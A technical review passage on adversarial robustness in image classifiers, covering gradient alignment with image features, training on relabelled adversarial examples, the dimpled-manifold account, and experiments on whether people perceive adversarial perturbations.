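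In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024) tested the effect of controlling only the length of the input gradient during training. They trained Swin transformers, a type of vision transformer, on ImageNet. Besides the usual loss $L$, they minimised $\|\nabla_xL\|_1$, the sum of the absolute gradient values at each unperturbed image. This penalty favours no particular data direction. As in the linear case, it approximates adversarial training against small $\ell_\infty$ perturbations, but it requires no attacks.

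They measured alignment as the correlation across pixels between the logarithm of the image's edge strength and the logarithm of the gradient's size. Edge strength at each pixel is the sum of the squared horizontal and vertical changes in brightness. The table also includes a network they trained to align its logit gradients with edges. Accuracy under attack is for AutoAttack with an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 4/255.

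| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) | Edge correlation of a logit gradient | Edge correlation of the loss gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 84.2 | 0.0 | −0.45 | −0.44 |
| Penalty on gradient length | 77.8 | 51.6 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Adversarial | 77.2 | 56.2 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Edge alignment | 76.8 | 35.0 | 0.61 | 0.39 |

The penalty on gradient length gave more than 90% of the robustness of adversarial training and the same correlation with edges. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also thought the gradients of the two networks looked alike. This contradicts Ganz and colleagues' claim that earlier work on penalising gradient length had not produced perceptually aligned gradients. The ResNet-50s that Etmann and colleagues trained with a length penalty had already become more robust and better aligned.

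Earlier attempts to match adversarial training by penalising gradient length had mostly failed on large datasets. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues attribute this to the ReLU, whose slope jumps at zero. Minimising the gradient requires differentiating it again, which works badly at such jumps. When they replaced the ReLUs in a ResNet-50 with GELUs, which have a similar shape but no corner, accuracy under attack after training with the length penalty rose from 6.8% to 30.0%. Adversarial training gave about 32% with either function. When a length penalty fails, the cause may therefore be a training problem rather than a difference between small gradients and robustness.

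### Training gradients to follow edges

Of the networks in these experiments, the edge-aligned one comes closest to testing direction alone. For each image, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues drew a class at random, favouring probable ones, and rewarded a high cosine between that class's logit gradient and the map of edge strengths. Training used no perturbed images and didn't directly penalise gradient length, yet the network reached 62% of the robustness of adversarial training. The researchers regard this as significant evidence that perceptual similarity causes robustness.

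However, the edge map is the same for every class, so it contains no information about how a cat differs from a dog. The robustness therefore cannot come from training the gradients to point from one class towards another. The reward probably reduced the network's unnecessary sensitivity to tiny changes in flat regions, where the standard network's gradients were strongest. This could also shorten the gradient.

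The ranking of the networks here also depends on which gradient is used. The edge-trained network is better aligned than the adversarially trained one when alignment is measured with the logit gradient, although it is much less robust. The loss gradient does not change when the same amount is added to every logit, and with this measure the edge-trained network's alignment falls between that of the standard network and that of the two more robust ones. Its accuracy under attack falls in the same place. Four networks are too few to establish a rule, but in this comparison alignment matches robustness better when it is measured with the loss gradient. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues tried to train the loss gradient itself to follow edges, but did not get good results.

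Their correlation also doesn't measure what the gradient depicts, because it discards the sign and compares only where the gradient and the edges are strong. A perturbation that outlines the original cat would correlate well with the edges, even if it contained nothing resembling the dog that the network now predicts.

### Alignment without much robustness

If alignment were enough for robustness, networks trained only for alignment should resist attacks whatever the target. Bell and colleagues tested this with a data manifold that they knew exactly. They projected MNIST digits onto a flat subspace using 28 principal components, and trained networks with two hidden layers on the projected digits. If $P$ is the projection onto the subspace, their training objective was

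$$L+\alpha\,\frac{\|\nabla_x f\|_2}{\|P\nabla_x f\|_2},$$

where $\alpha$ sets the weight of the alignment term. The fraction is 1 when the gradient lies entirely in the subspace and grows without limit as the gradient turns away from it.

Bell and colleagues also tried using the cosine as the loss, and the length of the part of the gradient outside the subspace, but training was most stable with the ratio. The ratio is 1 divided by the cosine between the gradient and its projection, so these two losses differ only in how much they change as alignment improves. At a cosine of 0.1, a small increase in the cosine reduces the ratio 100 times as much as it reduces a loss of 1 minus the cosine. At 0.5, it reduces the ratio only four times as much. Bell and colleagues suspect that the alternatives are less convex, and therefore less stable, when alignment is poor. They do not know whether this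 holds for other data or training methods.

Networks trained with the ratio as an objective had gradients closer to the subspace than those of a standard network, and slightly closer than those of an adversarially trained one. Their robustness increased only slightly, much less than with adversarial training. Bell and colleagues do not consider the improvement under PGD large enough to call the networks robust.

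This outcome makes sense for a flat subspace. Aligning the gradient with the subspace makes the network less sensitive to changes that don't occur among digits, but an attacker can still move the image within the subspace. Melamed and colleagues found that smaller initial weights had a similar limit. They protected against attacks perpendicular to the data but hardly affected attacks along it.

*Jacobian Adversarially Regularized Networks for Robustness* (2019) describes a less successful method, JARN, which trains a classifier together with a second network, the discriminator. The discriminator learns to distinguish the classifier's input gradients from real images, while the classifier learns to produce gradients that the discriminator classifies as real images. The paper reports better robustness on three image datasets, especially when JARN was combined with weak defences.

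Sarkar and colleagues later listed the CIFAR-10 accuracy of a variant, JARN-AT1, as 67.2% under the one-step fast gradient sign method, 50.0% under PGD with 5 steps, 15.5% with 20 steps and 0.26% under AutoAttack. A gradient can look like an image at the starting point while the loss rises steeply a short distance away. These results are a counterexample to the general claim that image-like gradients imply robustness, although a gradient that looks like an image does not necessarily point towards another class.

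Sarkar and colleagues first trained a student network to match a teacher network's gradient for the correct class. They then restricted the student's loss gradient to the pixels that the teacher ranked highest, starting with all pixels and reducing the share in steps to 50%. On CIFAR-10, the student reached 90.6% clean accuracy and 54.7% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 87.3% and 44.0% for ordinary adversarial training.

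The teacher was adversarially trained, so this does not show that the location of the gradient produced the robustness. When the teacher was instead adversarially trained on another dataset and then trained normally on CIFAR-10, the student's accuracy under 20-step PGD fell from 59.6% to 46.6%. The student also learned to minimise the squared difference between its gradient and the teacher's, which copies length as well as direction. Accuracy under the same attack was 41.4% without this term, but 54.8% without the discriminator. The students may therefore have inherited the small size of the teacher's gradients as well as their location.

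### Which causal claims hold

The claim with the broadest support is that making a network robust gives it more image-like gradients. Adversarial training, smoothing and a penalty on gradient length all have this effect, although only the first uses adversarial examples. All three also reduce the network's response to small changes in the image, so it is hard to tell whether robustness produces image-like gradients or both result from removing the same unnecessary sensitivity.

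Training for alignment can also produce robustness, but how much depends on the target. Class images and diffusion scores gave large gains, edges gave a moderate one, and membership of a data subspace gave very little. None of these results separates the effect of the gradient's direction from the effect of its size. That would require comparing networks whose gradients point in different directions but are equally long relative to the differences between their logits. In 2026, Salvatore and colleagues described a related kind of alignment, between the dimensions of machine and human perception, as only a likely prerequisite for robustness, and they had not tested it with training that changed the dimension.

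None of these designs by itself shows that alignment makes a perturbation recognisable to people. Ganz and colleagues come closest, because they trained gradients to point towards pictures of other classes and then saw features of those classes in the attacked images. But the training also made the networks robust, and it may have made the perturbations coarser. JARN could be a useful comparison, since it trains gradients to look like images and can still leave a network fragile. If viewers could name the target class from such a network's perturbations, robustness would not be necessary for recognition.

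## Training on relabelled adversarial examples

A perturbation that looks like static may still contain information about the class it makes a network predict. Ilyas and colleagues tested this by training new networks on adversarial examples whose labels look wrong to a person.

### The experiment

The procedure has four steps:

1. Train a standard network on ordinary images with correct labels.
2. For each training image, choose a target class and add a small perturbation that makes the network assign the image to that class.
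3. Give the perturbed image the target's label. A photograph that still plainly shows a dog might now have the label "cat".
4. Train a new network from scratch on these images and labels only, and test it on ordinary images with correct labels.

In the random version, each image got a random target class. In the fixed version, the original class determined the target, so every dog might become a "cat" and every cat a "deer". The table gives percentage accuracy on ordinary test images.

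| Training data | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images, correct labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Perturbed images, random targets | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Perturbed images, fixed targets | 43.7 | 64.4 |

Guessing would give 10% on CIFAR-10.

With random targets, a dog's ears and snout appear equally often with every label, so visible features don't help the model predict labels in training, though they don't reduce its test accuracy either. The attack may also add a trace of the target class's visible features. Ilyas and colleagues cite a measurement by Gabriel Goh showing that this leakage can produce a small amount of test accuracy.

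The fixed version is a stricter test because a dog's ears and snout now predict the label "cat" throughout training. A network that relied on them would label ordinary dogs as cats and get almost every test image wrong. To reach 43.7% accuracy, the new network must have used something else for many images, even though the visible features also predicted its training labels.

Ilyas and colleagues conclude that the perturbations contain features that predict the class of ordinary images but that people do not see. Standard networks learn these features even when visible ones are available.

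### Robust and non-robust features

They call a useful feature $f$ robust if part of its correlation with the label survives the worst allowed perturbation:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\,y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma\quad\text{for some }\gamma>0.$$

A tail would probably pass this test, while a faint texture might not. A small perturbation cannot remove the dog from a photograph, so the robust features still indicate "dog". The information that links the image to "cat" must therefore be mostly in non-robust features.

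In a companion experiment, they tried to remove the non-robust features from the training data. They changed the pixels of an unrelated image until it produced almost the same activations in the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network as a training image $x$, then gave it the label of $x$. A new network trained on such images without attacks was accurate and considerably robust. When they matched the hidden layer of a standard network instead, the new network was accurate but had almost no robustness. Vulnerability therefore depends on the features available in the data as well as on the training method.

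Robust and non-robust features may be less distinct than their definitions suggest. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that non-robust features rely on the same underlying patterns as more robust ones, so they may be more interpretable than they look in the perturbations.

The link to cosine similarity is explicit in the two-class Gaussian model of Ilyas and colleagues, where images with label $y=\pm1$ have mean $y\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$. The most accurate classifier has weights $\Sigma^{-1}\mu$, so it gives more weight to coordinates that vary little within a class.

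In a two-coordinate example, $\mu=(1,\,0.2)$ and the variances are 1 and 0.01. The second coordinate contributes 4% of the squared length of the mean difference but predicts the class better, with 97.7% accuracy on its own compared with 84.1% for the first. The classifier's gradient is $(1,20)$, and its cosine with the mean difference is 0.24.

For a slightly simplified form of adversarial training with an $\ell_2$ limit, they prove that the learned mean stays the same while the learned covariance becomes

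$$\Sigma_r=\tfrac12\Sigma+\tfrac1\lambda I+\sqrt{\tfrac1\lambda\Sigma+\tfrac14\Sigma^2},$$

where $\lambda$ is smaller for stronger attacks. With $\lambda=1$, the cosine in the example rises to 0.97, while accuracy on unperturbed data falls from 98.7% to 86%. Adversarial training improves alignment here by making the classifier give up most of its use of the best predictor.

### A boundary close to the image manifold

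Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, explain the same perturbations without referring to features. They picture the image manifold as a sheet floating in a box, with images of two classes scattered over it. They propose that the decision boundary runs almost parallel to the sheet and very close to it, rather than cutting through it like a wall between the classes. The boundary makes small bends, which they call dimples, to pass just below the images of one class and just above those of the other.

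In this account, the boundary first moves towards the sheet during training and then bends around individual images. This is easier than building a winding wall, because the boundary can pass below one image and above its neighbour with only a slight bend. The network does this by making its output change steeply perpendicular to the sheet, so a tiny step in that direction changes the label. Such a step need not look like the target class, because the nearest real images of that class lie along the sheet.

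They observed both phases directly in networks with two or three input dimensions. For a ResNet50 on CIFAR-10, they measured the average distance from test images to the boundary, which dropped during the first few passes through the training data and then fluctuated without dropping further. This fits their account, but a network that simply becomes more sensitive during training could show the same curve.

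The model also offers an explanation for why the perturbations of robust networks are recognisable. Shamir and colleagues suggest that adversarial training deepens the dimples and leaves the distances along the manifold nearly unchanged. The gradient would then turn towards the manifold even if the network learned no new features. By contrast, Ilyas and colleagues hold that adversarial training changes which features the network uses.

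### Attacks on and off the manifold

To test their model, Shamir and colleagues estimated the tangent space at each image with an autoencoder. They ran three versions of $\ell_2$ PGD, one unrestricted, one with every gradient step projected onto the tangent space, and one with every step projected onto the directions perpendicular to it. For CIFAR-10 they used only planes and cars, and for ImageNet only goldfish and white sharks. The table gives the mean length of the perturbations needed to change the label.

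| Dataset | Tangent dimensions | Unrestricted | On-manifold | Off-manifold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 16 of 784 | 1.01 | 3.68 | 1.05 |
| CIFAR-10 | 128 of 3,072 | 0.30 | 1.87 | 0.305 |
| ImageNet | 3,584 of 150,528 | 0.149 | 0.849 | 0.152 |

On-manifold perturbations had to be about four to six times as long as unrestricted ones, while off-manifold perturbations were at most 4% longer. The on-manifold attacks still succeeded. *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (2022) also starts from the finding that on-manifold adversarial examples exist, and examines how much of the networks' poor performance under attack is due to them.

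Shamir and colleagues also projected the unrestricted perturbations onto the tangent space. They report the ratio of the full length to the projected length, which is the inverse of the tangent share.

| Dataset | Measured ratio | Ratio for a random direction | Approximate tangent share | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3.68 | 7 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.59 | 4.89 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
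| ImageNet | 5.5 | 6.48 | 0.18 | 0.15 |

The perturbations are nearly perpendicular to the tangent space, as almost any vector would be when the tangent space has so few dimensions. They were closer to perpendicular than a random direction only on CIFAR-10, and only slightly. Shamir and colleagues give this random baseline and suggest that MNIST differs because even a linear model can classify it.

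The attack lengths add little independent evidence. If the network is linear near the image, restricting the attack to the tangent space makes the perturbation longer by exactly the measured ratio. This predicts factors of 3.7, 5.6 and 5.5, and the attacks gave 3.6, 6.2 and 5.7. A network whose gradient pointed in a random direction would give factors of 7, 4.9 and 6.5. The large difference in length between on-manifold and off-manifold attacks is therefore mostly due to there being many more directions off the manifold than on it.

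The estimated manifold is also coarse compared with the perturbations. The mean distance between an image and its reconstruction was 2.1 for MNIST, 7.9 for CIFAR-10 and 38.8 for ImageNet, or about 2, 26 and 260 times the length of an unrestricted perturbation. The reported mean squared errors imply smaller distances, but for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet even those exceed the perturbations. The autoencoder therefore loses detail much larger than the perturbations, and some of it could be real variation among photographs.

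Shamir and colleagues found the on-manifold perturbations visually meaningful. One opened the loops of an 8 to make a 2, and another shortened a plane's wings to make a bird. The off-manifold ones looked like low-level noise around the object. Projection alone could explain why the on-manifold changes look structured, but not why they fit the target class. On ImageNet, the on-manifold changes were still too small to alter the image noticeably.

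### Another reading of the relabelling result

The dimpled-manifold model can also explain why relabelled training works. Suppose the original network's boundary for "cat" lies a distance $h$ below every cat image and $h$ above every other image.

- To turn a cat into a "deer", the attack moves it down by $2h$, to the other side of the boundary.
- To turn a bird into a "cat", the attack moves it up by $2h$.
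- The new network needs a boundary below the raised birds, which have the label "cat", and above the lowered cats, which have the label "deer".
- If it leaves the same gap $h$, its boundary lies $h$ above the sheet near the birds and $h$ below it near the cats.

The new network places its boundary where the original one was. Ordinary cat images lie above this boundary, so the new network classifies them correctly. In this account, the new network learns the location of the original boundary from the perturbations, so ordinary images need not contain any hidden features.

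The argument depends on the gap. The same training images would also fit a boundary that passes above the sheet near the cats and below it near the birds. A network with that boundary would classify ordinary cats as deer and ordinary birds as cats. The model does not explain why training should lead to one solution rather than the other, and an accuracy of 43.7% suggests that training is far from doing so consistently.

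### When perturbations are enough to learn from

Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*, analyse relabelled training in networks with one hidden layer and two classes. They assume that the $N$ training images are nearly perpendicular to one another. By an earlier theorem, such a network, trained for long enough, then makes the same decisions as a linear classifier with the weights

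$$q=\sum_{n=1}^N\lambda_n y_n x_n,$$

where the $\lambda_n$ are positive numbers. The best $\ell_2$ perturbation of length $\varepsilon$ towards a target label $t_n=\pm1$ is $\varepsilon\,t_n\,q/\|q\|_2$, a weighted sum of all the training images.

If the perturbed images are still nearly perpendicular, the theorem applies to the new network too. Its weights are

$$\sum_n\lambda'_n t_n\Big(x_n+\varepsilon\,t_n\frac{q}{\|q\|_2}\Big)=\sum_n\lambda'_n t_n x_n+\varepsilon\Big(\sum_n\lambda'_n\Big)\frac{q}{\|q\|_2}.$$

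Each perturbation contains the factor $t_n$ and is multiplied by its label, which is also $t_n$. Since $t_n^2=1$, all the perturbations add up in the direction $q$, whatever the targets are. With random targets, the images are multiplied by random signs and largely cancel.

For a test image that is weakly related to many training images, the contribution of the mislabelled images is at most of order $d/N$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions, while that of the perturbations is of order $d/\sqrt N$. With enough images, the perturbations contribute more, and the new network agrees with the original one. The exceptions are test images that closely resemble a few training images and have little in common with the rest.

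With fixed targets, the two contributions can grow at the same rate, so there is no such guarantee. Training with fixed targets can still work, for example when all training images are exactly perpendicular to each other and equally long, and the attack moves each one to its mirror image in the original boundary. Mirroring preserves lengths and angles, so the theorem applies again. The new classifier is the mirror image of the original with its labels swapped, which is the same as the original. This is the linear counterpart of the $2h$ step in the dimpled-manifold account, and it works whether or not anyone can recognise what the weights depict.

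The theory permits only perturbations of order $\sqrt{d/N}$, while the limits used in practice are usually of order $\sqrt d$. *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* (2024), a follow-up by the same researchers, assumes very wide networks instead of perpendicular images and obtains results for any data distribution.

Kumano and colleagues also repeated the experiment with other attacks, including one limited to changing a few pixels. In another version, they added the perturbations to random noise instead of images, so that no visible object could influence training. The table gives percentage accuracy on ordinary test images.

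| Perturbation and targets | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_2$, random | 92.9 | 54.8 | 77.1 |
| $\ell_2$, fixed | 38.4 | 25.1 | 42.8 |
| Few pixels, random | 28.4 | 10.5 | 54.9 |
| Few pixels, fixed | 0.7 | 1.3 | 16.8 |
| $\ell_2$ on noise, random | 27.9 | 30.2 | 10.2 |

The 0.7% for MNIST shows how strict the fixed version is. The target was always the next digit, and this network evidently learned to give the visible digits their wrong labels. On CIFAR-10, the new network learned nothing useful from perturbations added to noise. Kumano and colleagues suggest that noise may be too different from photographs for the network to learn features that carry over to them.

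Perturbations can also teach a new network labels that no feature predicts in general, as one of their simulations shows. The "images" that the original network learned were random noise with random labels. The new network was trained only on other noise with added perturbations. With 10,000 dimensions and 10,000 noise samples, it still gave 99% of the original images their original labels. Because those labels were random, the perturbations must have passed on what the original network had memorised. Relabelled training therefore shows that perturbations encode the original network's decision rule. That rule reflects real regularities if it also works on images that neither network was trained on, as in the experiment by Ilyas and colleagues.

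### Whether the two accounts conflict

Shamir and colleagues describe the two accounts as complementary and associate off-manifold directions with non-robust features. Both accounts can be right, for example when an image has many weakly informative pixels.

Suppose that two classes differ in one visible pattern, whose strength is $+3$ in one class and $-3$ in the other, with a standard deviation of 1. They also differ in 10,000 pixels. Each pixel averages 0.003 above its usual value in one class and 0.003 below it in the other, and the class with the higher average is chosen at random for each pixel. A shift of 0.003 is less than one step on a scale of 256 grey levels. Each pixel also varies independently from image to image, with a standard deviation of 0.1.

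A single pixel predicts the class correctly 51.2% of the time. The sum of all the pixels' deviations, each multiplied by its pixel's sign, averages $+30$ in one class and $-30$ in the other, with a standard deviation of 10. It therefore predicts the class with 99.9% accuracy, as well as the visible pattern does.

A perturbation that changes every pixel by 0.006 against that pixel's sign moves the average sum from $+30$ to $-30$. It has an $\ell_2$ length of 0.6 and looks like static when scaled up, because the signs are random. Its cosine with the visible pattern is 0, and its cosine with the difference of the class means is 0.10, because the visible pattern makes up 99% of that difference's squared length. The perturbation contains as much information about the class as the visible pattern does, but a person could not name anything in it.

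An autoencoder that kept only the visible variation would classify this perturbation as entirely off-manifold, although it follows a real difference between the classes. Someone who already knew the 10,000 signs could compare the perturbation with them and get a cosine of 1.

The example also reproduces the gap in accuracy between random and fixed targets. With random targets, the visible pattern does not predict the training labels, so a new classifier relies on the pixel sum and classifies 99.9% of ordinary images correctly. With targets that are always the opposite class, the visible pattern and the pixel sum predict the training labels equally well, so the best classifier for that training data weights them equally. On ordinary images the two indicate opposite classes, and the classifier's accuracy is 50%. If the perturbation changes each pixel by 0.009, the pixel sum gets twice the weight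 and accuracy rises to 91%.

The accounts do conflict if ordinary images do not vary at all in the directions perpendicular to the manifold. No feature in those directions could then predict the class of an ordinary image. The perturbations would reflect only the original network's arbitrary assignment of classes to sides of the manifold, as with the frozen random weights in the two-layer networks of Melamed and colleagues.

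Transfer between networks is evidence against this strict version. Independently trained networks often misclassify the same adversarial examples, which would be surprising if each had made its own arbitrary choice. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the fixed-target images made with a ResNet-50. Architectures that learned more from these images were also fooled more often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples when given standard training instead. They take this as a sign that different networks learn similar non-robust features from the data. Shamir and colleagues list transfer as the main open problem for their model, and hope that the common shape of the image manifold will help explain it.

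Ilyas and colleagues also cite perturbations that Preetum Nakkiran designed not to transfer. These changed the predictions of the network they were made for, but a new network trained on them did not learn to classify ordinary images well. If marking the original network's decision boundary were enough for the new network to learn, these perturbations should have worked too. A perturbation can therefore change a network's decision without containing anything that predicts the class of ordinary images, so the relabelling result does not hold for every adversarial perturbation.

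## Tests of what people see in perturbations

In most studies so far, the researchers themselves judged whether a perturbation looked meaningful. Experiments with independent viewers either show people an amplified perturbation by itself and ask what it depicts, or show them a perturbed image and check whether their answers change. The two methods can give different results, because a perturbation that is easy to name when amplified and shown alone may be too faint to change people's answers about a photograph.

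### Averaging over many networks

*Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* starts from the idea that the perturbations of ordinary networks already contain recognisable features, but these are hard to see. Noise in the gradient obscures them, and each network has learned only some of the features that identify an object, so its perturbation shows only fragments. Both the noise and the fragments differ between networks, so averaging the perturbations of many networks for the same image should cancel the noise and combine the fragments.

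The main experiment used 200 ImageNet photographs, ten from each of 20 classes such as tree frog, ambulance, teapot and lemon. For each photograph, the researchers

1. made ten copies for each of 270 networks and added slightly different Gaussian noise to each copy;
2. attacked every copy with its network;
3. averaged the 2,700 perturbations.

As calculated earlier, averaging can turn a weak alignment with a shared pattern into a strong one. Averaging over noisy copies helps less than averaging over additional networks would, because ten perturbations from one network also share that network's peculiarities. When the researchers averaged only over networks, without noise, the features still appeared but were less distinct.

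The averaged perturbations still worked as attacks. To compare perturbations of equal size, the researchers kept only the signs and changed every pixel value by 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. Four test networks classified 81.8% of the original photographs correctly, and 82.0% after random changes of the same size. Averaged perturbations from the basic iterative method (BIM), an attack much like PGD, reduced this to about 13%. Perturbations from a single ResNet-50, one of the four, reduced its own accuracy to 0% but the average accuracy of the other three only to 63.3%. Averaging thus keeps the parts of perturbations that fool most networks but loses some that are specific to one, so a result about averaged perturbations may not hold for a single network's perturbation.

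### Naming the object

The researchers divided the 200 averaged BIM perturbations into four sets of 50. Twelve people labelled each set, choosing from the 20 classes. The researchers dropped the highest and lowest scores in each set, and the mean accuracy of the rest was 80.7%, compared with 5% for guessing.

Before showing people the perturbations, the researchers reversed their signs and adjusted their brightness and contrast to match ordinary photographs. The correct answer was the class of the original photograph, not the class that the networks switched to. People therefore recognised the object that the attack was meant to hide.

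The researchers also let pixel values go outside the range of 0 to 1. Attacks usually keep values within this range, but doing so would have inflated the score. An attack limited to this range cannot brighten a pixel that is already white, so after the sign reversal, white areas of the photograph would tend to look bright in the perturbation too, whatever the networks had learned.

They did not show people any perturbations from single networks, so the test doesn't measure how much averaging improved human recognition. They used other networks to classify both single-network and averaged perturbations. The table gives the percentage that these networks assigned to the class of the original image, for BIM, the Carlini–Wagner attack and DeepFool, which looks for a short path across the decision boundary.

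| Images | Guessing | Perturbations from one network | Averaged perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 5 | 5.5, 4.5, 5.0 | 56, 38, 38 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 9, 10, 10 | 63, 46, 21 |
| MNIST | 10 | 18, 46, 17 | 57, 44, 68 |

Single-network perturbations were recognisable above chance for digits but not for photographs. The digit result fits the digit-like weights that Tanay and Griffin saw in linear classifiers. But networks are a poor substitute for human viewers here. VGG-16 scored 56% on the averaged BIM perturbations for ImageNet, while people scored 80.7%, so people might also see something in single-network perturbations that VGG-16 does not detect.

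The list of 20 classes probably also helped people. Someone who sees only a round yellow patch can pick "lemon" from a list that also contains "bullet train" and "great white shark". Asking people to name the object without a list would have been a stricter test.

*Searching for the Essence of Adversarial Perturbations* (Menn, Feng and Lee, 2022) is an earlier version of the study. It reports the same 80.7% for people and the same VGG-16 scores, so the two papers describe one experiment. It calls the recognisable information the "key conspirator" in the networks' mistakes, while the later version notes that other factors may contribute.

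The evidence that the recognisable part of a perturbation is important comes from splitting each averaged perturbation along the outline of the object. The part inside the outline reduced the test networks' accuracy from 81.8% to between 32% and 37%, depending on the attack. The part outside covered a larger area but reduced accuracy only to between 61% and 69%. Changes to the object therefore affect accuracy more than changes to the background. But the part inside the outline may also contain noise, so this result doesn't show that the recognisable part fools the networks.

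### Masking and generation

The averaged perturbations showed two effects, masking and generation. In masking, the perturbation looks like a negative of the object and lowers the contrast of the features that identify it. In generation, the perturbation adds features of another class. Masking was typical of untargeted attacks, which succeed with any wrong label, and generation was typical of targeted attacks.

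When the target for a photograph of a hen was "cock", for example, the averaged perturbation made the crest larger and redder and the feathers more brilliant. When the target for a Siamese cat was "tiger", it added orange fur and stronger stripes. The researchers chose similar classes on purpose, because there are many ways to turn a car into a snake, and if each network uses a different one, the features cancel in the average. They tested only masking with viewers, so the 80.7% does not measure whether people can recognise the target class.

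A masking perturbation points in the opposite direction to the image itself, so its cosine with the centred image should be negative. A generating perturbation should point towards images of the target class. The difference of two class means combines both directions, because it subtracts the average of one class and adds the average of the other, so a high cosine with that difference can't distinguish masking from generating.

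The study also suggests why one robust network may be enough to produce recognisable perturbations. Adversarial training favours shorter gradients, and noise lengthens a gradient without improving the classification. Training would then remove the noise within a single network, as averaging does across many. The researchers did not test this explanation.

### Cosines between perturbations

The same study measured how similar the perturbations from different attacks were for the same photograph, using only the part inside the object's outline.

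| Perturbations | Mean cosine between attacks |
|---|---|
| One network | 0.13 to 0.31 |
| Averaged over networks | 0.40 to 0.58 |
| Averaged over networks and noisy copies | 0.43 to 0.64 |

The researchers expected the increase, because the features that identify an object do not depend on the attack and the noise does.

These cosines compare perturbations with each other, not with data. Two perturbations with a cosine of $c$ can both be perpendicular to a given data direction, or both have a cosine as high as $\sqrt{(1+c)/2}$ with it, which is 0.75 for $c=0.13$ and 0.91 for $c=0.64$. Every value in the table is thus compatible with either no alignment or strong alignment with the data. All the attacks also used the same networks on the same photograph, so their averages would share any features those networks have in common, whether or not those features resemble real images.

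### Brief viewing

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tested whether adding perturbations to photographs led people to make more mistakes. They attacked ten ImageNet networks at once, because a perturbation that fools many networks is more likely to fool another observer. They gave each network an initial layer that blurs the image away from its centre, as the eye does.

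The 38 participants saw each photograph for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by high-contrast noise patterns that cut processing short. They then chose between two classes, such as cat and dog. The perturbations changed pixel values by up to 32 out of 255, which is visible but leaves the object clear given enough time.

Perturbations could cause mistakes just by lowering the picture's quality. To control for this, Elsayed and colleagues also turned each perturbation upside down before adding it to the photograph. This keeps the perturbation's size and the fineness of its pattern, but the pattern no longer matches the photograph. The upside-down perturbations changed the predictions of two test networks for fewer than 1.5% of images. Each participant saw up to three pairs of classes, and in 61 of the 91 combinations of participant and pair, accuracy was lower with the upright perturbation than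 with the upside-down one. The average difference was clear for pets and vegetables and borderline for spiders and snakes ($p=0.05$).

In another condition, neither answer was correct. Participants might see an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog" and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". With perturbations of up to 40, they chose the target class significantly more often than half the time for all three pairs. A loss of image quality cannot explain this, because it would not favour one wrong answer over the other.

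The inverted perturbation has the same length and spatial frequencies as the upright one but a different cosine with most data directions. The difference in errors between the two shows that coarseness alone does not determine how a perturbation affects people. Alignment with data might explain the difference, but Elsayed and colleagues did not measure any cosine, and turning a perturbation upside down also moves it off the edges it was meant to strengthen or weaken.

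### Small perturbations without a time limit

Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, used smaller perturbations and let people look as long as they liked. Their first experiment used brief viewing and had the same number of participants as the 2018 study, in total and for each pair of classes, so it is probably the same data. People made errors more often than with the inverted control, by 4 to 9 percentage points. In a version without a time limit, 50 other people mistook cats for dogs or the reverse in 13.5% of trials, compared with 8.9% for the control. Veerabadran and colleagues accept that large perturbations may work partly by hiding informative parts of the image.

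Their main experiments avoid this problem. Participants saw two altered versions of the same photograph side by side and chose the one that looked more like a given class, such as a cat. One version had a perturbation towards that class. Perturbations could change each pixel value by at most 2, 4, 8 or 16 on a scale of 0 to 255.

| Photograph | Other version | Participants | Choices of the predicted version above 50% (95% interval, percentage points) |
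|---|---|---|---|
| Shows the class | perturbed away from the class | 389 | 3 to 5 |
| Shows something else | same perturbation, mirrored left to right | 396 | 5 to 7 |
| Shows something else | perturbed towards a third class | 389 | 5 to 7 |

Each comparison has a weakness. In the first, people might have chosen a picture only because it was sharper. In the second, the mirrored perturbation may be less noticeable, although a separate control indicated that people did not base their choices on distortion. The third rules out a general preference for one of the pictures, because people chose differently between the same two pictures depending on which class the question named. But they had to answer odd questions, such as which of two omelettes looks more like a cat.

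The effect on people is reliable but tiny. At the smallest perturbation limit, people chose as predicted in 52% of trials in the third comparison. If they guessed whenever the perturbation did not influence them, the perturbation determined about 4% of their choices. A network that was not used to make the perturbations gave the predicted answer in 85.3% of trials.

Perturbations from networks without adversarial training can contain class information that people respond to, even if the perturbations look like noise. Calling such features "non-robust" should therefore not imply that people are completely insensitive to them. These results don't mean that people could name what the perturbations depict, since slightly preferring one of two nearly identical pictures requires much less than recognition.

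In another experiment, Veerabadran and colleagues showed 396 people pairs of perturbations with a limit of 16, one from a convolutional network and one from a self-attention network, which lets distant parts of an image interact directly. People more often chose the self-attention version as closer to the target class. The self-attention perturbations also had stronger edges. Across image pairs, the difference in edge strength correlated with people's choices at 0.16, which accounts for less than 3% of the variation in ranks.

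### Perturbations from robust networks

The effects are much larger when the perturbations come from robust networks. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, showed online participants perturbed photographs for 200 milliseconds each and asked them to choose one of nine animal categories. The perturbations came from a standard ResNet-50 and three others trained against $\ell_2$ attacks with limits of 1, 3 and 10.

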